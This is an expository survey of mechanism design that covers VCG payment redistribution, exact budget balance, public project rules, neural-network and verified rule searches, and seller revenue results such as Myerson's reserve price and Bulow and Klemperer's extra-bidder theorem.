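The result can fail when high values are rare. Suppose 90% of values are spread evenly between 0 and 5 and the rest between 5 and 10. The best single price, 3, leaves the group with 3.81 on average. The group can do slightly better by also transferring the item when the owner's value is between 3 and 5 and the other person's is above 5. The buyer then pays 5 but the owner can receive only 3, so the group loses 2. It also loses 2 when both values are above 5, but this happens only 1% of the time, and the average rises to 3.84.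 In *Optimal allocation of an indivisible good*, Shao and Zhou (2016) likewise find that the best rules are balanced for one class of distributions, while for some others the best rule is a hybrid of VCG and a balanced rule.

Random rules hardly help. In 6,000 simulated cases, Drexl and Kleiner found that the best random rule outperformed the best deterministic one in about 3 per cent, always by less than 1 per cent. In those cases, the random rule always let some money leave the group.

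They strongly believe that balanced rules remain optimal with more bidders, but they have no proof. They suggest naming a provisional owner, ignoring her value, and letting her sell the item to the others in a second-price auction with a minimum price. For uniform values the best minimum is 0.50. The average losses are then as follows:

| Bidders | Bailey–Cavallo | Worst-case optimal | One bidder left out | Owner with minimum price |
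|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 | 0.0417 |
| 3 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 |
| 4 | 0.1000 | 0.1714 | 0.0500 | 0.0344 |
| 5 | 0.0667 | 0.0889 | 0.0333 | 0.0271 |
| 10 | 0.0182 | 0.0080 | 0.0091 | 0.0090 |
| 20 | 0.0048 | 0.00002 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |

With four bidders, the provisional owner's auction loses less than any continuous efficient rule can, since Guo and Conitzer calculated that such a rule must lose at least 0.0375. With ten bidders, however, the worst-case optimal rule loses less than the provisional owner's auction, and with twenty it loses almost nothing. If balanced rules are optimal in large groups too, the best one must lose much less than the provisional owner's auction does.

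### Relying on what bidders expect

A group can have both efficiency and exact balance if truthful bidding only has to be best on average, given what each person believes about the others. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) introduced a rule that achieves this, and Arrow described it the same year. The rule assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each set of values is and that the designer knows these beliefs.

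VCG charges a winner for the value that the others lose. The Bayesian rule uses the value that the others can expect instead. Let $e_i(v_i)$ be the average total value that the others will get from the efficient decision if member $i$ reports $v_i$. She receives this amount and pays an equal share of what each of the others receives:

$$T_i=e_i(v_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}e_j(v_j).$$

Member $i$ receives $e_i$, and each of the other $n-1$ members pays $1/(n-1)$ of it, so the transfers always add up to zero. Of these amounts, a member can influence only her own $e_i$. Adding it to her value for the decision makes her average utility equal to the average total value of the decision, apart from an amount she cannot change. Truthful reporting maximises that total.

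Suppose the four members believe that values are uniform between 0 and 10. Then $e_i(v)=7.5\,(1-(v/10)^4)$, and the transfers are:

| Bid | Expected value to the others | Transfer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −6.26 | 3.74 |
| 8 | 4.43 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 7.03 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 7.31 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| **Total** | | **0** | **10** |

The group keeps the full 10, but the runner-up has to pay 0.35 without getting the item. Before she knew the other bids, she could expect to gain from taking part, but Cavallo points out the weakness that the rule promises only this expected gain. Drexl and Kleiner show that with two bidders whose values come from the same distribution, nobody ever ends up worse off. The table shows that this isn't true with four bidders.

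The runner-up would also have done better by lying if she had known that someone else would bid 10. By bidding zero, she would have received 2.72 instead of paying 0.35. The rule therefore requires that members share the designer's beliefs and don't learn each other's values. Housemates who know each other well could easily learn each other's values. Cavallo adds that if the designer estimates the distribution from earlier rounds, bidders may have a reason to distort those estimates.

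### Keeping the payment rule uncertain

Bidders can instead be uncertain about how the group will divide the money. Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, considers organisations such as clearing houses that may not be allowed to keep any surplus. Before the bidding, the organisation publishes several payment rules, each of which balances the budget exactly. After the bids are in, an outside event that nobody can influence selects one rule. The bidders know which rules are possible but not how likely each one is.

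Suppose three people bid 9, 6 and 1. In a second-price auction the first gets the item and pays 6. Odahara replaces that payment with two possible rules:

| Bid | Second-price auction | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **0** | **0** |

For any bids, rule A leaves the first person's second-price payment unchanged and divides the total revenue equally between the other two. Rule B leaves the other two's payments unchanged and gives the total revenue to the first person. These roles stay with the same people no matter who wins.

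The worst case is rule A for the first bidder and rule B for the other two. In their worst case, all three pay exactly what they would in the second-price auction. The method assumes that each bidder judges a bid only by its worst case. If so, she rates every possible bid as she would in the second-price auction, and truthful bidding remains best. Nobody pays more than in that auction under either rule, so participation is voluntary.

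The group keeps the full value of 9. On the same bids, the Bailey–Cavallo rule returns 2.67 of the 6 in payments, so the group keeps 5.67. Leaving one person out at random would give the group 8 on average.

But bidders have a reason to overbid unless they consider only the worst case. If the person with value 6 bids 8, she still loses, and her rebate rises from 3 to 4 under rule A and stays at zero under rule B. Her worst case is the same, so by Odahara's standard she is indifferent between bidding 6 and 8. However, if she thinks there is even a small chance of rule A, she expects to gain by overbidding, just as she would with an equal split of the revenue.

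The bidders must also be uncertain about how likely each rule is. If everyone knew that the two rules were equally likely, the bidders' expected payments would add up to zero, because each rule balances, and so could not add up to the 6 that the second-price payments require. A little uncertainty is enough to avoid this contradiction, but the payments then become large. Suppose everyone knows that each of three rules will apply at least 27 per cent of the time. Odahara's menu could then charge the winner 14 for an item worth 9 to her, and no balanced menu with the same worst-case incentives could keep every possible payment below 10.

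People who see the rules applied repeatedly may learn how often each comes up, so Odahara recommends the method for occasional settlements. Bidders who also give some weight to the best case can still be truthful under a recalculated menu, but only if their weight on the worst case is more than $1/n$ and the designer knows that weight. When an organisation does not have to return all the money to the bidders, Odahara considers the Bailey–Cavallo rule more robust.

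### Finding the best balanced rule by computer

A group that rejects random draws and assumptions about beliefs might try to compute the best rule for its own situation. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether this can be done in a reasonable time. He prepared the question for a research programme in 2015 and posted it publicly in October 2026.

Conitzer's version has a fixed number of people, for example two, and a finite list of possible outcomes. Each person has a finite list of possible types, with known probabilities, and her type is how much she values each outcome. The rule must choose one outcome for each combination of types, balance the budget exactly, be strategy-proof and leave nobody worse off. Conitzer asks for a method that finds the rule with the highest average welfare, in a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of these lists.

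If rules may choose outcomes at random, linear programming can find the rule with the highest average welfare that meets all the conditions. The unknowns are the probability of each outcome and each person's payment, for every combination of types. Average welfare and the conditions are all linear in these unknowns. Two people with 11 possible values each and two possible outcomes give 121 combinations and only 484 unknowns. Nath and Sandholm used this kind of program for their lower limits.

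A deterministic rule requires every probability to be exactly 0 or 1. In the small example, that leaves $2^{121}$ ways of choosing the outcomes, and averaging two of them generally gives a random rule, not a deterministic one. The payments can still be any real number, so the problem becomes a mixed integer program, and no known method solves all such programs quickly.

Conitzer doesn't know whether the best rule can be found quickly when payments must balance exactly, though the answer is known for two closely related problems. If payments are allowed and money can leave the group without counting as a loss, VCG solves the problem immediately. If payments are forbidden, finding the best deterministic rule is NP-hard even when only one person reports anything, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that researchers believe are hard. Exact balance lies between these cases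 because it allows payments but restricts them. For two bidders and one item, Drexl and Kleiner's theorem reduces the search to a default owner and a single price, but it requires continuous values and their condition on the hazard rate. No such shortcut is known for Conitzer's problem, which allows arbitrary outcomes and preferences.

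## Can payments be returned when a group decides on a shared project?

In an auction, the item goes to one person and the others do without. Everybody can use a bridge once it exists, so the group only has to decide whether to build it. Economists call this the public project problem. Suppose the four members with values 10, 8, 5 and 4 have a common fund of 26, which they can either spend on a bridge or divide equally, at 6.50 each. The bridge is worth 27 to them in total, so the efficient decision is to build it. VCG charges each member for the effect of her report on the others:

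| Value of the bridge | Others' value of the bridge | Others' share of the fund | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 19.50 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 19 | 19.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 22 | 19.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 | 19.50 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **3** |

The first two members pay because, without them, the others would have kept the money. The members end up with 24, less than the 26 they could have had by dividing the fund without asking anyone.

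The loss can be much larger, as when one member values the bridge at 26 and the others have no use for it. She pays 19.50, and only 6.50 stays in the group. Guo and colleagues credit Moulin with showing that VCG guarantees exactly $1/n$ of first-best welfare here. They point out that a simple vote without payments, in which the group builds if anyone says yes, guarantees the same share.

### Why Cavallo's rule returns nothing

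Cavallo's rule bases each member's rebate on the lowest revenue that could result from any report she might make, and for a shared project that is always zero. If the others value the bridge at 19.50 or more, she could report 26, and the group would build it even if any one member's report were left out. If they value it at less, she could report zero, and the group would not build it, again even if any one report were left out. In both cases no member's report changes the decision, so nobody pays.

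A rule can therefore give one member a rebate only if it sometimes charges another member more than VCG does. For this reason, the literature on projects doesn't require voluntary participation. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that Rob (1989) and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) found conditions on the cost per person and the distribution of values under which, if participation must be voluntary, the chance of building the project approaches zero as the group grows.

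The other difficulty is that the decision depends on whether the reports add up to more than the cost, so a small change in anyone's report can reverse it. Unlike with identical units, the best rule isn't linear even for three people.

### The condition on the charges

In the standard model, all amounts are shares of the project's cost, so the project costs 1, and each of $n$ people has a value between 0 and 1. Let $s$ be the total of the reported values. The group builds if $s\ge1$, and otherwise each person keeps $1/n$. First-best welfare is $S=\max(s,1)$. Capping values at 1 doesn't matter, because any rule for capped values extends to higher ones with the same guarantee.

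By Holmstrom's theorem, the designer can choose only the Groves charge, which this literature writes as $h(\theta_{-i})$, where $\theta_{-i}$ is the list of everybody else's reports. Each person's utility is $S-h(\theta_{-i})$, so the group's total is $nS$ minus the sum of the charges. A rule runs no deficit and guarantees a share $\alpha$ of first-best welfare if, for every list of reports,

$$(n-1)\,S \;\le\; \sum_i h(\theta_{-i}) \;\le\; (n-\alpha)\,S.$$

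The left side prevents a deficit and the right side limits the waste. The problem is then to find a function $h$ of $n-1$ values that maximizes $\alpha$.

### How much could any rule guarantee?

In 2012, Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, derived upper limits on $\alpha$ by requiring the condition to hold for only a few lists of values. The signed sum from the auction case gives the same limit for four people. Let each person value the project at either zero or half its cost:

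| People with value ½ | Profiles | Sign | First-best welfare | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | + | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 4 | − | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | + | 1 | +6 |
| 3 | 4 | − | 1.5 | −6 |
| 4 | 1 | + | 2 | +2 |
| **Sum** | | | | **−1** |

The charges cancel as before, so the signed sum of the waste is $-3\times(-1)=3$. The waste in the eight profiles with a plus sign must therefore total at least 3. First-best welfare in those profiles totals 9, so in at least one of them the group loses at least a third of its first-best welfare. No rule can therefore guarantee four people more than two-thirds of first-best welfare.

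A rule that reaches this limit must lose exactly a third in each of those eight profiles, including the one in which nobody wants the project. Under such a rule, four people who have a fund of 26 and do not want a bridge would lose 8.67 of the fund, while VCG would let them divide all of it.

With $n$ people, the critical values are zero and $1/b$, where $b$ is $n/2$ rounded down. The limit is $\frac23$ for three people, $\frac57$ for five, $\frac{13}{18}$ (72.2 per cent) for six and 77.8 per cent for ten. The formula that Naroditskiy and colleagues published gives 86.8 per cent for six and 88.2 per cent for ten, apparently because its sum includes one extra term at the end. Later papers repeat those figures. The formula agrees with the signed sum for the other sizes from three to ten.

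In a large group of $n$ people, the smallest loss that the limit allows is about $0.8/\sqrt n$, or roughly 8 per cent for a hundred people. Naroditskiy and colleagues conjectured that some rule reaches the limit for every $n$, because adding many more lists of values to their computer search never lowered the limit. If they are right, the unavoidable loss approaches zero as the group grows.

Even then, leaving one person out at random would lose less on average, at most 1 per cent for a hundred people. An efficient rule instead offers a guarantee that holds for every list of values and does not depend on chance.

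For three people, Naroditskiy and colleagues found a rule that reaches the limit of two-thirds. Each person's charge depends on the other two people's values and is linear within each of four regions of those values. The rule gives up voluntary participation, so it can leave a person worse off. For example, if two people each value the project at its full cost and the third has no use for it, VCG collects nothing, but this rule charges the third person a third of the cost and gives the other two a sixth of the cost each.

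### Rules for larger groups

The three-person rule had no obvious extension to four people, so Naroditskiy and colleagues used a heuristic. Each member receives $1/n$ of an estimate of the total VCG payment, calculated as if her value were that of another member drawn at random. Each member then pays $1/n$ of the largest deficit that any report of hers could cause. This guarantees at least 35 per cent for four people and 39 per cent for six, but the calculation took too long for larger groups.

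*Competitive VCG redistribution mechanism for public project problem* (Guo, 2016) gave the first rule with a guarantee for any number of people. The rule averages VCG payments, as described in *An asymptotically optimal VCG redistribution mechanism for the public project problem* (Guo, 2021), and guarantees 10.2 per cent in large groups.

A much better rule followed three years later. Guo (2019), in *An Asymptotically Optimal VCG Redistribution Mechanism for the Public Project Problem*, picks three people and adapts a three-person rule to them. Each one's charge depends on the values of the other two and the total of everybody outside the trio. Averaging over all possible trios removes the element of chance. The result guarantees

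$$\frac{n+1}{2n}$$

of first-best welfare, which is two-thirds for three people and approaches one half in large groups.

This rule wastes nothing if the values add up to at least four times the cost. Any three people account for at most three times the cost, so the rest value the project enough to justify building it. Guo calculates that with 20 people and values spread evenly between zero and the full cost, the rule wastes nothing at least 95 per cent of the time. But with such values, the average person would pay half the cost of the bridge themselves. The waste matters for projects that are only just worth building, which are the ones a group is most likely to argue about.

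Guo also found a rule whose guarantee approaches 100 per cent, provided that every value is a fraction with a denominator no larger than some constant $C$. If the values add up to less than 4, fewer than $4C$ people can have a positive value, so in a large enough group nearly everybody reports zero. When a person reports zero, the other people's reports add up to the full total. If at least two of the three people picked report zero, the charges for that trio are exactly right.

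With $C=10$, the guarantee is 55 per cent for 10,000 people and 95 per cent for 100,000. Guo considers the assumption mild because money comes in whole cents. But the required group size grows with the square of $C$. If a project costs \$1,000 and people state their values in whole dollars, it takes nearly 100 million people to guarantee even half. Without the assumption the rule fails badly, collecting almost three times first-best welfare if everybody values the project at exactly $1/n$.

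### Networks and misleading samples

*Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* describes an attempt to find better charges by training neural networks, as Manisha and colleagues had done for auctions. With ten people, a network trained on random values seemed to guarantee 89.6 per cent when tested on 20,000 random lists. The researchers then trained a second network to search for lists on which the first performed badly. On some of these, the charges totalled only three times first-best welfare instead of the required minimum of nine, leaving a large deficit.

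The random tests missed these cases because values drawn evenly between 0 and 1 almost never produce a close decision. The total of ten such values averages 5, and the chance that it falls below 1 is one in 3.6 million. Naroditskiy and colleagues had already had the same problem when they tested plain VCG on a million random lists for ten people. The worst result they found was 82.7 per cent, although the true guarantee is 10 per cent.

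For groups of four to ten people, training the two networks against each other gave higher ratios than all earlier rules. These ratios still came from samples, and the second network supplied half of the lists.

The paper also reports networks trained for the best average result and calls them near-optimal. For ten people with evenly spread values, their average loss was 0.3 per cent. VCG without rebates loses less than 0.02 per cent on average in the same case, because it collects nothing unless the ten values total less than 1.9, which happens about once in 6,000 draws. With four people whose values cluster around half the cost, the network loses 11 per cent on average and VCG almost nothing.

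*Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) replaces sampling with an exact search. Each hidden unit in the network outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the charges are linear in the values once the set of active units is fixed for each person. A mixed integer program can therefore represent each unit's state as a zero or a one and find the list of values that violates the condition most. For one rule with ten people, the exact search showed that the true guarantee was 68.5 per cent, compared with an estimate of 76.5 per cent from 10,000 random lists.

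The search also helps improve the rule. Training continues on the worst lists found so far, and the program then searches for new ones. If the final network can still run a deficit of at most $\epsilon$, adding $\epsilon/n$ to every charge removes it but slightly weakens the guarantee.

The program needs a zero-one variable for every hidden unit and every person, so it can handle only tiny networks, and these usually train badly. Guo therefore starts with a larger network and removes the least important units. This follows the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large network probably contains a small one whose starting weights happen to be good. If the small network fails, he goes back to the original weights and removes units again, using the lists on which the earlier attempts failed.

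The table shows the share of first-best welfare that each rule guarantees. It includes corrected upper limits for six and ten people, and the sampled figures are estimates.

| People | VCG | Guo's 2016 rule | Guo's 2019 rule | Networks, sampled | Networks, verified | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.4% | 66.7% | – | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 45.9% | 62.5% | 63.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
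| 5 | 20.0% | 40.2% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 38.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 36.0% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 35.2% | 56.3% | 65.4% | 69.3% | 75.5% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 33.9% | 55.6% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 33.6% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 69.0% | 77.8% |
| 20 | 5.0% | – | 52.5% | – | 54.7% | 83.7% |

For four and five people, the verified rules come within 0.01 percentage points of the limit, which settles the conjecture for those sizes apart from rounding errors in the networks. For six people, Guo reports a gap of 15 points, but the gap to the corrected limit is less than one point. For 20 people, the networks can have only six hidden units, and they barely improve on the 2019 rule.

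The four-person rule needs only five hidden units. In the example with a fund of 26 and values of 10, 8, 5 and 4, it wastes 5.55, compared with 3 under VCG. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* proves that when everybody has an equal share in the cost, no other rule without a deficit collectively dominates VCG, so a rule that does better than VCG for some values must do worse for others, as in this example. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* notes that this isn't always true with unequal shares.

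### A guarantee that approaches 100 per cent

In October 2026, Guo proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that, for any values between 0 and 1, the guarantee can approach 100 per cent as the group grows without limit, which verified networks can't establish.

The proof starts from a charge that would be perfect if the rule could use it. Let $g=\max(1-s,0)$ be the shortfall, the amount by which the reported values fall short of the cost, and let $s_{-i}$ be the total of everyone's reports except person $i$'s. The charges

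$$h = s_{-i}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,g$$

add up to exactly $(n-1)S$, so nothing would be wasted. But the shortfall depends on person $i$'s own report, so the rule has to estimate it from the others' reports. The estimate must be very accurate, because the waste is $n-1$ times the average error.

The rule replaces the missing report with one drawn at random from the list and averages the shortfall over all possible draws. The 2012 heuristic is based on this idea. To simplify the analysis, Guo first lets the draw include the person's own report, which the final rule can't do. Averaged over everybody, the estimate then equals the average shortfall after removing one random report from the total and adding another random one, possibly the same one.

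If the bridge in the example cost 28 instead of 26, the shortfall would be 1. The 16 possible trades give an average of 1.94, so the first estimate is 0.94 too high.

**Estimating the error.** The size of this error also depends on the unknown total, but its formula is known. The rule can therefore estimate the error as it did the shortfall, by filling in the missing report, and correct the first estimate. The correction has its own error, which the rule estimates next, and so on. In the example, the estimate falls to 1.41 after the second round and 1.29 after the third.

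**Bounding what remains.** Guo proves that after $m$ rounds the remaining error $\varepsilon_m$ satisfies

$$|\varepsilon_m|\;\le\;\frac{1}{H_m}\cdot\frac{s}{n},\qquad H_m=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m.$$

The bound is a multiple of the average report $s/n$, so many tiny values are no harder to handle than a few large ones. The assumption about denominators is therefore unnecessary.

To prove it, Guo writes the shortfall function as a combination of cosine waves of every frequency $u$. A random trade keeps the shape of each wave and multiplies its height by

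$$q(u)=\Big|\frac1n\sum_{j}e^{\mathrm{i}u\theta_j}\Big|^2,$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the estimate leaves a fraction $1-q(u)$ of the wave, and $m$ rounds leave $(1-q(u))^m$. Adding up the waves gives

$$|\varepsilon_m|\;\le\;\frac1\pi\int_0^\infty\frac{(1-q(u))^m}{u^2}\,du.$$

The harmonic number comes from the series for the logarithm. If $y=1-q$, then $H_m\,y^m \le y+\frac{y^2}{2}+\dots+\frac{y^m}{m}\le-\log q$. It remains to show that

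$$\frac1\pi\int_0^\infty\frac{-\log q(u)}{u^2}\,du\;\le\;\frac sn.$$

For this step Guo uses complex analysis. The average inside $q$ is also defined for complex $u$, and because no report is negative, its absolute value is at most 1 in the upper half of the complex plane. At the point $\mathrm{i}y$ it is at least $e^{-ys/n}$. Guo applies the classical Poisson–Jensen inequality with this value to limit the integral of the logarithm along the real line, and letting $y$ go to zero gives the bound.

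The final rule excludes each person's own report and calculates their charge using draws from only the other $n-1$ reports. In a large group this rarely matters, but every round of corrections multiplies the number of draws. Guo shows that the exclusion adds at most $\frac{4m2^m}{n}$ times the average report to the error.

**Preventing a deficit.** The total error is then at most $b$ average reports, where

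$$b=\frac1{H_m}+\frac{4m2^m}{n}.$$

The estimate may be too low, which would cause a deficit. The rule therefore adds a surcharge of $\frac bn\,s_{-i}$ to each person's charge, which that person can't influence. Together the surcharges cover the largest deficit the error could cause. If the estimate is too high, both the resulting surplus and the surcharges are wasted, so the group can lose up to a fraction $2b$ of first-best welfare and is guaranteed the remaining $1-2b$.

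### How slowly the guarantee grows

More rounds reduce the first part of $b$ and increase the second. With about $\frac12\log_2 n$ rounds, both parts shrink as the group grows, and the guarantee is $1-O(1/\log\log n)$. The loss is therefore at most a constant times $1/\log\log n$, which falls very slowly.

Even with the best number of rounds for each group size, the formula guarantees nothing until the group has about 10,300 people. It guarantees 26 per cent for a million people and 43 per cent for eight billion, the population of the Earth. It passes 50 per cent, which the 2019 rule already guarantees, only at about 150 trillion people. A 90 per cent guarantee would require a group so large that writing out the number of people would take more than 80 million digits.

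These figures come from the bounds in the proof, and the rule may do better in practice. In the small example, the error after three rounds is 0.29, while the bound is 3.68. Guo points out that a less crude estimate of the effect of removing each person's own report could improve the loss to the order of $1/\log n$. That would still be far from the conjectured $0.8/\sqrt n$.

Calculating the charges directly also takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. Estimating them from random draws is fast and keeps truthful reporting the best strategy, but the rule then avoids a deficit only on average.

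AI systems did much of the work on the proof. Guo posed the problem and stated the theorem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed to find a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then found the method of repeated corrections and a first proof, which people couldn't read. Guo directed more than twenty rewrites and checked every line. The argument with the Poisson–Jensen inequality came mostly from the AI assistants, and Guo chose among several versions they offered.

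## How does this aim differ from that of a seller who wants more bidders?

A group without a seller loses any payment it can't return. For an outside seller, the same payment is income. One identity connects the two aims:

$$\text{value of the decision} \;=\; \text{bidders' gains} \;+\; \text{money paid out}.$$

With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the second-price auction splits the value of 10 into 2 for the bidders and 8 for the seller. Bailey–Cavallo rebates raise the bidders' share to 8.50 and leave the seller 1.50. The total stays at 10 as long as the item goes to the highest bidder, so any gain for the seller is an equal loss for the bidders.

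Among efficient, strategy-proof and voluntary rules, VCG without rebates earns the seller the most. For a single item, the difference between what a bidder pays for winning and for losing must equal the highest competing bid. Nobody would agree to pay for losing, so the winner can't pay more than the second-highest bid. A group of bidders instead wants to get back as much of that money as it can without running a deficit.

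Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, prove that VCG also collects the most on average of any efficient, voluntary rule when truthful bidding only has to be best on average. The result covers several items and bundles if bidders' values are independent. The proof uses the fact that if two truthful rules make the same decisions, a bidder's average gains under them differ by the same constant at every value. VCG gives nothing to a bidder with value zero, and a voluntary rule can't give her less, so no efficient, voluntary rule can give a bidder with any other value less than VCG does.

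Like Holmstrom's theorem, the result holds only if the range of possible values has no gaps. In Krishna and Perry's example, one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 3, and the other's lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The seller can charge the second bidder an extra $\frac16$, win or lose, whenever she reports a value of at least 2. If her value is exactly 2, she gains $\frac12$ on average after the fee, the same as if she reported 1, so she has no reason to lie. The seller therefore earns more than under VCG.

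The most a seller could collect also determines whether exact budget balance is possible when truth-telling only has to be best on average. Krishna and Perry show that an efficient, voluntary and balanced rule exists exactly when the highest-revenue version of VCG doesn't lose money on average. This condition holds for a group that auctions a common item, but not for an owner trading with a single buyer. For example, if the item is worth 1 to the owner and 6 to the buyer, VCG charges the buyer 1 and pays the owner 6, a loss of 5.

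### Refusing to sell

A seller who cares only about revenue can do better than VCG by giving up efficiency. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out how she should sell a single item when she doesn't know what the buyers would pay. His solution divides a winner's value $v$ into two parts:

$$v \;=\; \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)} \;+\; \left[v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}\right].$$

The first part is what the bidders keep on average, and the part in brackets goes to the seller. The group in Hartline and Roughgarden's model has to burn its payments, so it maximises the first part. A group that could return every payment would maximise the whole of $v$ and always choose the highest bidder.

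For uniform values between 0 and 1, the seller's part is $2v-1$, which is negative below 0.50. The seller should therefore keep the item unless someone bids at least 0.50. The winner pays the higher of this reserve price and the second-highest bid. Bidding truthfully is still best for each bidder, because her bid doesn't change the price she faces.

With four bidders, the reserve price raises average revenue only from 0.600 to 0.613. It leaves the bidders 0.038 worse off, because the item sometimes goes unused even though a bidder wants it. With a single bidder, the reserve price is the seller's only source of revenue and earns her 0.25 on average.

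The best reserve price in this model doesn't depend on the number of bidders. In *Optimal Reservation Prices in Auctions*, Levin and Smith (1996) call this result puzzling because it conflicts with common practice. They show that if bidders' information is correlated, the best reserve approaches the seller's own value as the number of bidders grows.

If bidders differ in ways the seller knows about, she may also pass over the highest bidder. Suppose the first bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the second's is uniform between 0 and 2. The seller's parts are then $2v-1$ and $2v-2$. A value of 0.90 from the first bidder beats 1.30 from the second, who has to offer at least 0.50 more than the first to win. This handicap makes the second bidder pay more when she wins.

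Public sellers often have other priorities. Krishna and Perry point out that Congress required the US Federal Communications Commission to sell radio licences in a way that ensured their "efficient and intensive use". Resale may not correct a bad allocation, because bargaining often fails when people don't know each other's values, as would also be the case in resale.

### What is another bidder worth?

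Setting the best reserve price requires knowing the distribution of values. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, show that a seller gains more from one additional bidder than from all this knowledge. For uniform values, the average revenues are:

| Bidders | Best possible auction | No reserve, one more bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.600 |
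| 4 | 0.613 | 0.667 |

The auction with the extra bidder doesn't always earn more than the one with the reserve price. If the first bidder's value is above 0.50, a seller facing her alone earns the reserve price of 0.50, whereas replacing the reserve with a second bidder would earn only $\frac{11}{24}$, or 0.458, on average. If her value is below 0.50, the seller earns nothing with the reserve but still earns some revenue with a second bidder.

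The general proof uses the seller's part of the winner's value, which Bulow and Klemperer call marginal revenue by analogy with a monopolist's. An auction's average revenue equals the winner's average marginal revenue. With one bidder and the best reserve price, the seller gets that bidder's marginal revenue or zero, whichever is larger. With two bidders and no reserve, she gets the larger of their marginal revenues, so the second bidder's marginal revenue replaces the zero.

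In the uniform case, the second bidder's marginal revenue ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero. Replacing a fixed zero with a random amount that averages zero can only help a seller who gets the larger of two amounts, because she benefits when the random amount is high and can fall back on the first bidder when it is low. The same argument works for any number of existing bidders.

The proof requires that bidders' values come from the same distribution and that marginal revenue rise with value. The new bidder must also value the item at least as much as the seller does. In the example with one existing bidder, setting the reserve price earns the seller more than adding a newcomer who has more than a one-in-four chance of not wanting the item. The seller needs one extra bidder for each unit she sells.

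The comparison with the best possible auction also assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and have independent information. If their information is correlated, the seller can generally design a mechanism that takes the whole gain from the existing bidders, and an ordinary auction with one more bidder can't beat that. Bulow and Klemperer's result then holds only against more standard mechanisms, such as those in which losers pay nothing and the bidder with the most favourable information wins.

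Bulow and Klemperer apply the result to the sale of the film company Paramount in 1993. Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom although it knew that QVC was also interested. It promised Viacom \$100 million and options on 24 million shares if someone else bought the company. Paramount's board argued that it had obtained a better price in return for shutting out competitors. QVC went to court and won, which Bulow and Klemperer consider the right outcome. Payments to a bidder can therefore also keep other bidders away.

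### When the bidders own the item

A group has less reason than a seller to welcome newcomers. For uniform values, the averages are:

| Bidders | Seller's revenue | Group's total with Bailey–Cavallo rebates | Gain per member | Left for a seller who pays these rebates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.194 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.100 |
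| 5 | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.153 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.891 | 0.089 | 0.018 |

Once a group has three members, each newcomer raises the total gain but lowers the average gain of the existing members. When a fifth person joins, the other four lose a total of 0.087 and the newcomer gains 0.153. All five could gain if the newcomer bought a share in the item. A fixed price of 0.10, divided among the four, would more than cover their loss and leave the newcomer a gain of 0.053. The price wouldn't affect anybody's bid. Two members gain from a third even without such a payment, because the Bailey–Cavallo rule returns nothing to a group of two.

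The last column shows why a seller wouldn't adopt these rebates to attract bidders. With five bidders, the rebates would cut her income from 0.667 to 0.067, a loss of 0.60. Without rebates, a fourth bidder adds only 0.10 to her income and a fifth adds 0.067. Her income under the rebates would even fall with each additional bidder, since she would keep only the part of the payments that the rule fails to return.

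The seller could offer a fraction of each rebate without affecting truthful bidding. But if she has three bidders and wants a fourth, she can promise at most 20 per cent of the rebates without losing money on average. If she has four and wants a fifth, the limit is 11 per cent. Most of the money would go to bidders who would have come anyway.

### Bidders who have to pay to take part

Bulow and Klemperer do not analyse how a seller finds the extra bidder. The working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* objects that this omission matters for the result, because potential bidders decide whether an auction is worth entering. Inspecting a house or preparing a bid for a contract costs money that a losing bidder doesn't get back.

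McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with Entry*, suppose that anyone can pay a fixed cost to learn her value for the item and bid. People enter until the average gain from bidding no longer exceeds that cost. The seller's average revenue is then the winner's average value minus total entry costs, so the seller bears those costs indirectly.

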